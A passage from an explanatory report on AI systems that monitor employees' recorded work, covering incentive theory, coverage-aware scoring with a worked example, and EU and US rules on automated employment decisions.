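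The effect can also go the other way. A firm that breaks its promises may do badly whatever it measures, perhaps because its staff leave. In that case, better measurement mainly makes honest firms more profitable, so they have more to lose by cheating and can credibly promise larger bonuses. A better AI overseer could therefore either strengthen managers' discretion or destroy it, and nobody has measured which is happening.

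Baker and colleagues give the example of Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment that paid workers for each piece they produced. In a typical year, however, half of a worker's pay came from a bonus based on managers' views of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. Lincoln did very well over many decades, though one company's success can't show that the bonus was the reason. The retailer Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs, and they talked customers into work that their cars didn't need. Sears dropped the scheme in 1992.

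The second half of the paper analyses another arrangement, where the firm keeps the measure but lets a manager decide afterwards how much it should count. This would suit an AI overseer. Ruth's manager could accept that her recorded output was low but decide that it should have little effect on her pay, because she spent most of that year keeping two teams from interfering with each other's work.

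For simplicity, the model assumes that the manager sees contributions correctly, and it leaves favouritism for later work. But the ratings Scullen and colleagues analysed reflected the rater's habits more than the performance of the person rated. Discretion is therefore a better remedy when the manager has worked near the person and has to give reasons that someone else can question.

### Leaving some work unrecorded

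Bernstein's curtain experiment suggests that people try more things, and hide less from each other, when their group has some privacy. A company could switch off transcripts for ordinary team meetings and ask someone to write down only the decisions. People could then voice doubts without leaving a permanent record, and the AI overseer would still have a record of what the team agreed.

This takes almost no effort to try, but it lowers coverage, which makes ratings based on the record less reliable. Privacy can also protect people who bully colleagues or skip safety checks. The risk is greater in a team whose results take years to appear, so that team would need another way for members to report misconduct.

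### An overseer that reports what it doesn't know

None of these remedies will make the record complete, so readers need to know how much is missing. An AI overseer could state on each page how much of the work it estimates the record covers, and treat gaps as unknown rather than as a sign that nothing happened.

The choice makes a large difference to Ruth. Suppose the overseer scores her recorded work and Dana's at 80 out of 100. The hours in the earlier example gave Ruth a coverage of 30 percent and Dana one of 72 percent. If nobody knows how good the rest of their work was, each person's overall score could be anywhere between these limits:

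lowest = coverage × score

highest = coverage × score + (1 − coverage) × 100

| | Coverage | Score for recorded work | Overall, if missing work counts as nothing | Overall, if missing work is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 72% | 80 | 58 | 58 to 86 |
| Ruth | 30% | 80 | 24 | 24 to 94 |

Counting missing work as zero puts Dana far ahead of Ruth, but the ranges show that the record isn't enough to rank the two engineers. Executives need to ask somebody about Ruth before deciding her raise.

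Estimating coverage is the hard part, but a company could do it by sampling periods of work. It might ask 200 people what they were doing during five random half-hours each, then check how many of those 1,000 half-hours left anything the overseer could read. If 420 did, average coverage of time is about 42 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 3 points, or somewhat more because answers from the same person resemble each other. Five half-hours are far too few to estimate one person's coverage, but the company could compare engineers with recruiters, or office staff with people who visit customers.

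People also need a way to correct their own pages. Ruth could add that she stopped the duplicated rebuild and name somebody in billing who can confirm it. The company would mark the entry as hers and check a random sample of such entries. It would also publish the share of disputes that staff win, which the Post Office never tracked. Corrections take time, and confident people will make more of them, so this works better alongside random audits than in place of them.

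No well-known trial has tested this whole design, so the case for it rests on reasoning and on evidence about its parts. In the test by Li and colleagues, some leading systems were much better than others at spotting questions that an archive couldn't answer. A company could test for this ability before choosing a system.

It is less clear whether managers would pay attention, since they might read "coverage 30 percent" and use the score anyway. A company could test this by auditing 100 employees thoroughly, then giving some managers pages with coverage figures and others the same pages without them. If the figures help, the first group's ratings should be closer to the auditors' findings, especially for people like Ruth.

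### What the law requires

Laws on software in employment decisions mostly give workers notice, an explanation, or human review. The Post Office Horizon prosecutions are a warning about human review. A criminal trial, with a judge and lawyers on both sides, is about as thorough as such review gets. Yet about 1,000 people were convicted, and the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry knows of only 50 to 60 who were prosecuted and not convicted, though there may have been more. Many defendants probably pleaded guilty to false accounting because a theft conviction would have meant prison, so no jury examined the data in their cases. The law also presumes that computer evidence is accurate, a rule that BCS (2025), the British professional body for computing, wants the government to review. Reviewers who start from the same figures and assume they are right will usually reach the same conclusion.

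The **EU AI Act**, the European Union's main law on AI, classes systems that evaluate or monitor workers as high-risk, according to Angene's *The Digital AI Omnibus* (2026). Employers were to face new duties from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties for high-risk systems of this kind now start on 2 December 2027, according to the official text from the Council of the EU (2026). Cuatrecasas' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists human oversight and telling workers and their representatives about the system among the postponed duties.

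Systems in use before that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Private companies therefore have a reason to install an AI overseer early. Lawyers will probably argue about whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change.

The act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on a high-risk system. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide written before the amendment, gives the right's start date as 2 August 2026 and notes that it applies even when a person makes the final decision. The amendment didn't change this article, but it postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. An explanation would help Ruth if it told her that she scored low for closing few tickets, because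 she would then know what to add, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to ask the billing team.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions with serious effects that companies make by software alone. According to ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence*, the restriction still applies when a manager approves whatever the software recommends, but not when a score goes to a committee with real discretion. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a score can count as the decision if others rely on it heavily. These rules don't require the committee to look at anything beyond the score and the record behind it.

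The GDPR also lets people have incomplete personal data about them completed, including by adding their own statement. This less well-known right fits Ruth's problem better. She could use it to add the corridor conversation to her file, though her employer could still give it little weight.

The EU's **Platform Work Directive** covers people who work through apps, such as delivery riders. According to Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive*, member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and some were running late. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that Germany had not published a draft by the end of September and that its government did not plan to extend the rules to other kinds of work. So the rules won't protect an office worker like Ruth.

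The directive goes further than the AI Act. It requires platforms to disclose how they process workers' data and limits automated decisions that significantly affect working conditions, according to Mondaq's *The EU Platform Work Directive*. It also bars platforms from processing workers' private conversations and gives workers a contact person with whom they can discuss the facts behind a decision. A worker could then raise something the platform's data left out, though this would help only if the contact person has the authority to act on it.

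**American states.** In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, a bill covering employers that relied mainly on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. It would have required a human reviewer to gather other relevant information, such as peer reviews and interviews with witnesses. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in such decisions and forbids discriminatory uses, but it doesn't address work missing from the record.

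California's privacy regulator had meanwhile adopted its own rules on automated decisions, including decisions about pay, promotion and dismissal. As adopted in 2025, they require businesses already using such systems to comply by 1 January 2027, including by notifying the people affected. The rules don't apply if a human reviewer understands the output, considers any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Employers who want to avoid the duties therefore have a reason to give reviewers more than a score. But the other information can all come from the written record. A reviewer could meet these conditions by carefully reading all of Ruth's tickets and confirming her low rating.
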